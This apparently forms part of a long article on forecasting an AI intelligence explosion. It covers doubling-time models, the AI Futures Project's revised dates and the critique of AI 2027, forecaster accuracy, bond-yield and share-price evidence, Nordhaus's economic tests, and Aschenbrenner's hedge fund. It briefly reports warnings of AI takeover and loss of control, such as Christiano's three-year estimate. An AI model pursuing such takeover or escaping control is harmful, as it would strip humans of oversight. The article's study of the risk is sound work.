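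As the singularity approaches, the range of forecast dates narrows only in proportion to the time left. If each improvement is a doubling, the expected time left is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 5–95% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. Once doublings take a month on average, the singularity is about 4.2 months away, but it could easily be two months or seven.

### Why is the expected wait infinite?

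Nobody knows the value of r. Li and colleagues turned one of the ranges that Chan and colleagues cite, 0.727 to 2.094, into a probability distribution, which gave a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait to reach infinity is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance that the wait is longer than five years and a 7% chance that it is longer than ten. When the cases where r is too low to reach infinity are included, the chance of reaching it within 17.3 months is about 37%.

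The average wait is infinite, even among only the cases where the singularity happens. In the smooth version of the equation, the wait is 1/(εg), where g is the starting growth rate and ε measures how far the loop is above the threshold. Small values of ε fall into bands from 0.01 to 0.02, from 0.005 to 0.01, and so on towards zero. Each band is about half as likely as the one before, but its waits are twice as long. Each of the infinitely many bands therefore adds roughly the same amount to the average.

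A forecaster who is unsure whether r is just above 1 can't give an average date, because no finite average exists. They can still give a median date or the chance of an explosion by a given year. Chan and colleagues' range for language models, 1.069 to 3.212, would make very long waits less likely, but the average remains infinite as long as the distribution gives some weight to values just above 1.

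### How early could anyone tell?

A government or company might not need an exact date if it could detect the start of an explosion. Li and colleagues asked how many improvements an observer would have to see to distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. To make the task as easy as they could, they assumed that the observer sees every improvement as it happens, knows the starting pace, and knows exactly how strong the acceleration would be if it were real.

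| Effect of each improvement on quality | Improvements needed | Average time taken | Average time left (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months (9.4–10.8) |
| 10% better | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months (4.4–6.9) |
| Twice as good | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months (0.85–2.8) |
| Ten times as good | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months (0.1–0.6) |

If each improvement doubles the quality of the software, the observer needs nine improvements. By then the software is 512 times as good as at the start, progress is about 11 times as fast, and about 1.7 months remain.

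An elevenfold speed-up can take this long to notice because random waits vary a lot even when the pace is steady. If improvements arrive every 4.5 months on average, about one wait in five is still shorter than a month, so two or three quick improvements in a row are weak evidence of a speed-up. After that, evidence builds up rapidly because each new wait differs more from what steady growth would produce. When improvements are small, twice as many of them provide about eight times as much evidence.

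Real observers would have less information. They see model releases and papers, often months after the discoveries behind them, and they don't know the starting pace. Li and colleagues suspect that not knowing the starting pace would raise the number of improvements needed by about 60% when improvements are small, although they haven't proved this. If an observer doesn't know how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number of improvements is enough to rule out arbitrarily weak acceleration.

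But a real observer can also use evidence that the calculation leaves out, such as the interviews and internal data that METR drew on at Anthropic. This evidence can show whether AI is speeding up progress before there are enough new models for the speedup to appear on a chart. That is a strong reason to measure what happens inside AI companies instead of waiting for the public trend to change.

### When would a response have to start?

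Because the date is so uncertain, Li and colleagues base the decision to act on the current doubling time. Suppose a response takes twelve months to prepare and must be ready before the explosion with 95% probability. If each improvement is a doubling, there is a 95% chance that the time left is at least 2.148 times the expected doubling time. The response must therefore start while the expected doubling time is at least 12/2.148 = 5.6 months. A response that takes six months to prepare could wait until the doubling time had fallen to 2.8 months.

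In their illustration, the expected doubling time has already fallen to 4.5 months when AI takes over the research. A response that takes twelve months and begins then would be too late 14% of the time. To have a 95% chance of being in time, it would have to begin earlier, while people were still doing part of the research.

Planners shouldn't use these numbers directly, because the numbers hold only if the equation is right, r is exactly 1.39 and every improvement is a doubling. The calculation also ignores chip shortages and the time needed to train and deploy each new system. With any fixed delay of that kind, the model no longer reaches infinity at a finite date. Even within the model, the rule refers to the expected doubling time, which nobody can observe directly. A three-month doubling could come from a process that averages two months or six, so a planner would need to observe several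 doublings to estimate the average, and the time left would shrink meanwhile.

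## How do forecasters turn trends into dates, and how have the dates held up?

Several curves fit METR's data about equally well, so forecasters have to add assumptions to get a date. The AI Futures Project publishes its assumptions, revises them every few months and grades its own past predictions, which makes its forecasts unusually easy to check. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after leaving OpenAI in 2024, and Eli Lifland is its other main forecaster.

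### From coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the path to superintelligence into three stages, starting with coding. The model extends the trend in METR's time horizons until it reaches the length a forecaster thinks an automated coder would need. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model adjusts the trend for slower growth in chips and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

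An automated coder can set up experiments quickly but may not be good at choosing which ones to run. The model's next stage is therefore about this skill, called research taste. It ends with a "superhuman AI researcher" that matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers unnecessary. The stage takes longer if a shortage of chips delays experiments, and less time if AI already has good research taste when it takes over the coding.

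After that, AI does all the research, and the feedback either strengthens or fades. The group checks whether better research taste alone, without more chips, would make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the one before. In its median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last, but in 38% of simulations the doublings get shorter. AI can still reach superintelligence without this effect if companies keep adding chips. Lifland gave a 30% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within one year and a 60% chance within three years.

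The model defines superintelligence as AI that is twice as far above the best humans as those humans are above the median professional, on virtually all intellectual tasks. This is more precise than most definitions, but it requires an interval scale for general intelligence, which nobody has.

### Which inputs are measured?

The group is open about the fact that only some of the model's inputs rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

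| Input | Main basis |
|---|---|
| Current time horizon and its doubling time | METR's measurements, though forecasters choose which years to count |
| Growth in chips and staff | Past growth, then a projection |
| Whether doublings of the horizon get easier | A theoretical argument |
| Time horizon an automated coder needs | Judgement |
| How fast AI's research taste improves | How quickly AI passed through the human range on other measures |

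A simplified calculation shows how much these choices matter. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a time horizon of 70 minutes at 80% success. If growth stays exponential and a working year is 2,000 hours, the horizon reaches one or three years on these dates:

| Doubling time | One-year horizon | Three-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | January 2031 | October 2031 |
| 4 months | September 2029 | March 2030 |

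In early 2026, Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and the required horizon from three years to one. Together, these changes bring the date forward by about two years in this calculation. Most of the shift comes from the doubling time, which is at least based on data.

The shape of the curve affects the forecast most, and it is one of the hardest choices to check against METR's data. In December 2025, Kokotajlo found that switching from an accelerating curve to an exponential one delayed his forecast for an automated coder by five years, to 2034. An exponential with a four-month doubling time gave 2030.

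### Six curves through the same points

The group used an earlier model to support *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story that describes month by month how AI companies might automate coding and then reach superintelligence during 2027. Lifland said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the group had tried to make the main events likely, but that many details were bound to be improbable. For example, they gave a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI systems develop in the story.

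Two months later, a computational physicist who writes as titotal took the model's code apart. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objected most strongly to a curve that the forecasters had given about 40% of the weight. It started with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together then take

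4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly more demanding than the automated coder, was a horizon of ten working years. On this curve, it takes about 37 months to reach that threshold from 15 minutes. It takes 45 months from 15 nanoseconds, so a starting horizon 60 billion times shorter would have delayed the forecast by only eight months.

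The forecasters had also treated the 10% as certain, although it largely determined the result. Their "exponential" alternative accelerated too, because they added a separate speed-up from AI-assisted research. When titotal ran that speed-up backwards, it implied AI had made progress about 66% faster since 2022, but one of the forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic, had estimated 3% to 30%.

METR had only 11 data points at the time, and titotal counted at least nine parameters in the full model. To show how weakly the data constrained the forecast, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit the data and read off when each would reach Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 months and Lifland's threshold of ten years. titotal did not endorse any of the curves.

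| Curve | 1.5-month horizon | Ten-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The *AI 2027* accelerating curve, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the pace of 2024–2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| A more gently accelerating curve | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve | Never | Never |

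The two fastest curves predicted a horizon of about 250 working hours by mid-2026, but Claude Mythos Preview's was 3.1 hours in April. METR's long-run exponential now looks too slow, because doubling every seven months would have turned 15 minutes in early 2025 into only about an hour by April 2026. The S-curve still fits the data because the 80% horizon had not reached its ceiling of ten hours, an arbitrary limit set by titotal.

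Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They dropped one of their arguments for acceleration and agreed that a graph they had shared did not properly represent the model. But they defended using judgement where data were missing and said their forecast was still the best available. A revised version gave a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* also argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

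They have a point, since leaving out AI's effect on research would mean assuming it has none, but this doesn't justify the curve. Forecasters can use a simulation to test many guesses about the size of an effect, whereas this formula, with its fixed 10%, made an infinite horizon inevitable within a few years.

### How have the dates moved?

Some apparent changes in the group's forecasts come from confusing the most likely year with the median. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads most of the rest over later decades, 2027 can be the most likely year even though the event will probably happen after it. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project complains that several newspapers exaggerated the delay by comparing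 the old most likely year with a new median.

Its record of medians goes back much further. The medians are for AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, and the earliest are rough reconstructions.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
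| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The new model of December 2025 moved the forecast date for full coding automation three to five years later. With median settings, the accelerating version of the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, and the new model gave December 2031. The group attributed about two years of the difference to a smaller benefit from AI-assisted research before coding is fully automated. The old model had left out the growing difficulty of improving software and contained a bug. Slower growth in chips and staff, the computing power needed for experiments, and revised estimates of the remaining inputs each added about a year. Most of the delay therefore came from correcting the model rather than from new evidence about AI, which added only a little.

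The dates then started moving earlier. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's new measurements were part of the reason. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he required for an automated coder because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which is much more subjective evidence.

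In August the AI Futures Project added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding, and moved its dates slightly earlier. Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making coding 2 times as fast, that the speedup minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would make coding 20 times as fast. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. If AI was making coding only 1.2 times as fast, the date is May 2029. The forecasts based on revenue and time horizons gave almost the same date as Kokotajlo's central guesses about coding speed. He found this reassuring, but he had chosen the inputs for all three methods himself.

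The largest change came in November, after METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Lifland and colleagues now all thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass the top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

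They checked the new date in several ways. A straight-line extension of the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff reported gave mid-2028. When they kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate of the current speed-up, the median was February 2027. Several of these methods depend on data from Anthropic or on METR's study of it, so an error in either source would affect more than one of them.

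### Good updating or weak evidence?

Forecasters should change their forecasts when new evidence arrives, even if that sometimes means reversing an earlier change. The group also never claimed much precision. In December 2025 Lifland gave an automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. An arrival in 2027 would be early but consistent with that forecast.

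But a forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Kokotajlo wrote in December that he had private information favouring earlier dates and expected his next revision to be earlier, which it was. His published median was therefore probably later than his evidence justified. Other forecasters' views are unstable too. One commenter under the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gave their own medians, then withdrew them in the same discussion after thinking about them more carefully.

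The revisions look like honest updates to dates that the data constrain only weakly. A correction to the model moved the median date by up to five years, and less than a year later one study of one company moved it most of the way back. The whole range of dates is much more informative than the median alone.

### How closely has reality followed *AI 2027*?

A detailed scenario contains more predictions to grade than a single date does. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that numerical measures of progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to 75%, and an August regrading gave 70–90%. The result also depends on the averaging method. In the original grading, averaging individual predictions gave 75%, while averaging categories of predictions gave 58–66%.

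Their worst benchmark forecast was for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They expected the top score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, more than the $18 billion they predicted. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation that matched the scenario, but 0.66 times the pace of the graph the group had published by mistake.

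The scenario greatly overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research by the end of 2025. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the authors' own estimate, the speed-up was only 17% of what the scenario predicted, and that the 65% figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centres. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. If METR's estimate is right, anyone who had assumed in February that the speed-up would stay far behind the scenario would have been badly wrong.

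The scenario's written predictions for 2026 did well at first. It called its early-2026 section "Coding Automation", and AI coding tools did become far more useful. It was also roughly right that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind. But its mid-2026 section predicted that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects, and the authors had seen no sign of this by August.

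At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This method is useful because it needs no formula for the time horizon, but it assumes that progress stays at the same fraction of the scenario's pace, and the scenario accelerates sharply in 2027.

### Do forecasters expect AI progress too early or too late?

In 2022, Lifland wrote that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, one in mathematics and one in general knowledge. Later forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people's predictions of AI's results for the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

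| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
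| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were too optimistic about one benchmark, too pessimistic about two and almost exactly right about the others. Their forecasts of AI's wider effects were less accurate. Revenue grew nearly fivefold during the year, while many had expected it to double or triple. They also expected the public to become much more worried than it did.

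People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as well as people who expected it later. This makes sense if they disagree mainly about how much benchmark scores reveal. Two forecasters can predict the same score on a coding test, while one thinks that score means AI research is nearly automated and the other thinks the hard part is still to come. We can therefore learn little about who is right about 2030 or 2040 from how well they predict next year's scores.

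### Brains, surveys and markets

Before AI could do long tasks, forecasters often compared computers with the brain. In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain. She then projected when that much would be available, counting better algorithms as extra computing power. Her median date for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution was 2050.

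Tom Davidson extended this approach to include AI's help with research. His model originally gave 2040 for human-level AI. According to the AI Futures Project, computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected, and updating the model with newer data moves its date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The forecast date can depend more on the growth rate than on the estimate of how much computing power a brain requires. If computing power grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency grows threefold, their combined growth is 13.5-fold a year, and a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by about 2.7 years. If the combined growth is only threefold a year, the same error moves the date by more than six years.

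Surveys don't require these calculations, but their results depend heavily on how the question is framed. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 for unaided machines to outperform humans at every possible task, but 2116 for machines to be able to do all human jobs. A machine that outperforms people at every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had not thought the questions through. Forecasts on prediction platforms were much closer to the AI Futures Project's. In late 2025, combined forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2030.

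AI companies gave some of the earliest dates. Anthropic predicted what it calls "powerful AI" by early 2027, which is now weeks away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defined the milestone more precisely and gave about a 6% chance of reaching it by then.

### What do forecasters expect at the end of 2026?

Forecasters who recently changed their dates have mostly moved them earlier. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In a November essay, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every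 field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to *Forbes Australia*. His warning is about losing control of AI, so it can't be converted into a median date for superintelligence. Someone could expect superintelligence within three years but think a takeover unlikely, or could fear a takeover by AI that isn't superhuman at everything.

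Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has long expected a slower transition. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median for full automation was 2040. Comparing that date with the AI Futures Project's 2027 exaggerates their disagreement, because automating the economy is a bigger task than automating AI research. It is fairer to compare his 20% with the project's 35–65% for AI that surpasses the top experts before 2028. They still disagree, since Erdil's probability is lower even though his forecast covers an extra year, but a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would not by itself prove him wrong.

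## How do investors act on the prospect, and what do market prices imply?

Investors often lose money when they get the timing wrong, while forecasters rarely do, so economists have looked in market prices for signs that investors expect AI to transform the economy. They often start with government bonds, because the payments on a bond don't depend on which AI company does best.

### The interest-rate test

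In 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed a test based on long-term real interest rates, which are interest rates after subtracting inflation. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have little reason to save for then, and people who expect AI to kill them have even less. If fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, interest rates rise. In the standard formula, the real rate is

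r = ρ + γg

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, and γ measures how much they dislike having more in some years than in others. With ρ = 1% and γ = 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. With γ = 2, the rates are 5% and 61%. A yearly chance of extinction works like extra impatience, so a 5% chance adds about five percentage points.

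Chow and his co-authors pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They inferred that either transformative AI, meaning AI that greatly speeds up growth or threatens human survival, was unlikely to arrive in that time, or investors were badly underestimating it. They later compared countries and found that medium-term real rates were higher where people expected faster growth, as Andrews and Farboodi (2025) recount in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* Earlier studies, some of which used short-term rates, had found a weak or even negative relationship. No country in the data has sustained growth of 30% a year, so using real rates to test for transformative AI extends the relationship far beyond the range where anyone has checked it.

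The test is also much better at detecting a consensus than a minority view. Suppose investors think growth will either stay at 2% for 30 years or jump to 30% after the tenth year. With ρ = 1% and γ = 1, the formula gives these yields for a real bond that pays everything back after 30 years:

| Chance of 30% growth after year ten | Yearly yield |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.35% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
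| Certain | 21.7% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth has little effect on the yield of a 30-year bond. If explosive growth happens, everyone will be so rich that the bond's payment is worth almost nothing to them, so a 10% chance of it lowers the bond's price by about 10%. Spread over 30 years, that raises the yield by only about a third of a percentage point.

The real yield on 30-year US government bonds rose from about 1.5% when Chow and his co-authors published their post to about 2.5% at the end of 2025. In this simple model, a 26% chance of explosive growth would account for the whole rise. But heavy government borrowing and central bank policy can also raise yields by that much, so the rise is weak evidence about AI. Still, it seems safe to conclude that most bond investors are not confident of 30% growth within ten years.

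Even that conclusion assumes that investors are paying attention and that the formula describes their behavior well. Many owners of long-term bonds, such as pension funds, buy them to match payments they owe and may not think about AI at all. A trader who thinks real rates are too low can borrow bonds, sell them, and buy them back more cheaply once rates rise. But the trader has to pay the interest on the borrowed bonds, and profits only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the money.

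Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. If growth brings new products as well as more of the old ones, people may want to save for the new ones. For example, someone who expects AI to find a treatment for ageing has a good reason to save so they can buy it when it becomes available.

Low real interest rates could also be compatible with explosive growth if the gains from AI go to a small group. The economist Caleb Maresca modelled an economy in which AI automates most human labour and households differ in how much they benefit. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The formula can still hold for the people who buy safe bonds, because they may expect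 to become poorer even as the economy grows.

### What happens to bond yields when a new AI model comes out?

Andrews and Farboodi looked at how yields changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. This approach avoids having to explain the overall level of yields. Long-term US yields fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

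To check whether this could be chance, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times, each time with random dates from the same years. After they corrected for the number of bonds tested, random dates would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time using 15 trading days either side of a release, and 13% of the time using 30 days.

They also divided the releases by whether forecasters on the platform Metaculus moved their median date for general AI earlier or later around that time. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases after which the date moved earlier, and did not change significantly around the other 13. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers had early access.

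The direction is the opposite of what the interest-rate test predicts for good news about AI. Read literally, the formula implies that an average release lowered investors' forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the first figure would add up to about 1.5 points, which is most of normal growth. A fall that large seems implausible during an AI boom, unless other news kept raising investors' expectations.

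Maresca's model offers one alternative, in which good news for AI's owners could hurt bond buyers. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests that yields can also fall without investors expecting less growth. If investors expect AI to improve the government's finances, government debt becomes safer and they accept a lower yield. PIMCO, a large bond manager, has used the study to argue that AI may lower real interest rates over the next few years even if it raises growth later.

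*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up by Daniel Björkegren, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones, which anyone can download. This would make sense if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but the paper covers only a small number of releases.

There is fairly good evidence that bond investors react to AI news. However, economists disagree about whether faster AI progress should raise or lower yields, so nobody can use yields to infer a date for the singularity.

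### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked in economic statistics for signs of a singularity, which he defined as a sharp and continuing acceleration of economic growth caused by computing and AI. Growth would speed up if information technology could easily replace ordinary inputs such as labour and buildings, because ever cheaper computing would then make up a growing share of the economy. Otherwise, the scarcity of those inputs would hold growth back. Quiggin asked a similar question about the demand for computing.

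Nordhaus worked out what the statistics should look like as a singularity approaches and compared this with the US record:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Owners of capital receive nearly all income | Their share was rising, but would take about a century to get there |
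| Capital goods become very cheap | Outside computing, prices were falling slowly |
| Capital grows much faster than output | It was growing slightly more slowly |
| Information technology makes up most of the capital stock | Its share was rising, but would take more than a century |

He concluded that the singularity was not near. His data predate ChatGPT, but newer productivity figures have not changed much. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that AI's effect on total productivity growth was still small and that the recent pickup probably had older causes. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but that productivity grew by only 0.07% after adjusting for how hard businesses were using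 their existing workers and equipment.

The last test in the table looks different now. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) puts US spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. All other private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. If these trends continue, information technology could make up most of the capital stock much sooner than Nordhaus calculated. But the spending reflects what companies expect from AI, so it would be about as high even if those expectations were wrong.

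Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, also estimated how much the boom has added to US output. Using the Federal Reserve's main economic model, he found that the data centres alone had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Spending above the earlier trend was 1.3% of GDP, but about a full percentage point of that was spent on imported equipment, which adds nothing to US output. Rising share prices also made people richer and more willing to spend, which brought the total to about 0.6%. These estimates exclude any productivity gains from using AI. Furman thinks such gains may have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

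An economic singularity has clearly not begun. But Nordhaus's tests would give little warning of an intelligence explosion, because AI could speed up research inside a few companies long before it changed national productivity. In Chan and colleagues' central case, progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months of AI taking over the research, and statisticians often keep revising productivity figures for longer than that.

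### Why isn't a share price a forecast?

The owners of AI shares profit if AI succeeds, but the price of a share depends on how much its owner would value the money as well as on how likely the profit is. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) describes investors who buy AI shares as insurance against a singularity in which AI replaces their work and reduces what they can afford. The shares would pay out just when these investors needed the money, so they will pay more for them than the expected profits justify. An AI system wrote everything in the paper except the preface, and Andrew Chen, a Federal Reserve economist, published the code that produced it.

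Suppose a share will be worth $100 in an ordinary future and $1,000 after a singularity, and everyone agrees that the chance of a singularity is 2%. Assume that γ = 2, so that an extra dollar matters four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. Leaving interest aside, the price depends on what the singularity does to the investor:

| Investor after the singularity | Value of an extra dollar, compared with an ordinary future | Share price today |
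|---|---|---|
| Dead, or has no use for money | 0 | $98 |
| Five times as rich | 1/25 | $98.80 |
| No richer or poorer | 1 | $118 |
| Half as rich | 4 | $178 |

Investors have the same forecast in every row. Someone who ignored the insurance motive would infer an 8.7% chance of a singularity from the price of $178, more than four times what investors believed, and would conclude from a price of $98 that investors had ruled it out.

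The top two rows show the main problem with betting on a singularity. The winnings hardly matter if AI makes everyone rich, and nobody can collect them if it kills everyone. The bet works as insurance only in the cases between, where AI makes some people poorer but courts still enforce their property rights.

Even then, the shares might pay too little. Chen points out that ordinary investors can't buy private AI capital, so much of the gain could go to its existing owners. He argues that this could justify government transfers to people who lose out, especially if a singularity makes the economy grow so much that the costs of taxation become relatively small.

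AI shares also rise and fall for reasons that have nothing to do with superintelligence, such as interest rates, competition and next year's orders. Andrews and Farboodi applied their method to Nvidia, whose chips several leading AI companies use, and found that its shares mostly moved no more around model releases than around random dates. An investor who expects superintelligence soon may still bet against a leading AI company if they think a competitor will take its profits.

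### Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has tied his investments to a forecast of superintelligence more openly than almost anyone. He published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024 and started a hedge fund of the same name soon afterwards. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a *New Yorker* description of the "Leopold trade", which meant buying shares in data-centre suppliers and betting against software companies that AI might replace.

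According to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026), Aschenbrenner's fund reported a portfolio of $13.68 billion on 18 May. It held shares in bitcoin miners that were converting their sites to host AI. It also held put options, which gain value when a share price falls, on $8.46 billion of shares in nearly every major AI chip company. Such filings leave out private stakes and most foreign shares, so the options may have partly offset other holdings. Still, the filing does not show a simple bet on superintelligence.

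The fund nearly collapsed in July. *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) reports that its assets fell from $45 billion to around $10 billion within the month, and that it had used leverage of up to 400%. If that means $4 of shares for every $1 of investors' money, a 17% fall in the shares would lose investors about two-thirds of their money. *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) reports that the fund owned shares in companies such as the memory-chip maker SK Hynix and the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy, which had dropped sharply as investors worried about the cost of the AI boom. The fund's lenders demanded cash, and it sold the shares it had bought with borrowed money to the investment firm Citadel.

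Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that the fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter. It was still up 88.5% for the year to September because it had gained about 439% in the first half. These returns are weak evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, since an investor whose forecast is correct can still go bankrupt before it comes true.

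Aschenbrenner became more confident after the losses. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that he made this forecast in a 167-page letter to investors dated 24 November. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), published by the Chinese news site Tencent, summarises his reasoning. He expects AI to advance as much in 2027 as it would in about three years at the 2024 pace (range two to six), because AI is speeding up AI research. His evidence includes METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, and a figure of about eight agent-workdays for every human workday at OpenAI, up from 0.7 in May 2025. The AI Futures Project also relied on METR's estimate in November, so the two forecasts are not independent.

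The letter also predicts that the leading AI companies will together earn more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were together earning at a yearly rate of $30.4 billion. To reach $1 trillion, that figure would have to grow about 5.7-fold a year for two years, slightly faster than its nearly fivefold growth in 2025. Such growth would be extraordinary, but it could happen without superintelligence if the companies had enough customers.

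Most of the fund's positions could gain value without superintelligence. Makers of memory chips and fuel cells profit if companies keep building data centres, however capable AI models become. The fund's stake in Anthropic depends on the company continuing to grow and holding off competitors. The prediction that more than 400 S&P 500 companies may turn out to have "limited value" depends most on superintelligence, because AI would have to replace much of what they do.

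### SoftBank

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, told shareholders in June 2024 that AI ten thousand times as intelligent as people would arrive within about ten years. In November 2025 SoftBank announced that it had sold all its Nvidia shares for $5.8 billion, and by the end of that year it owned about 11% of OpenAI.

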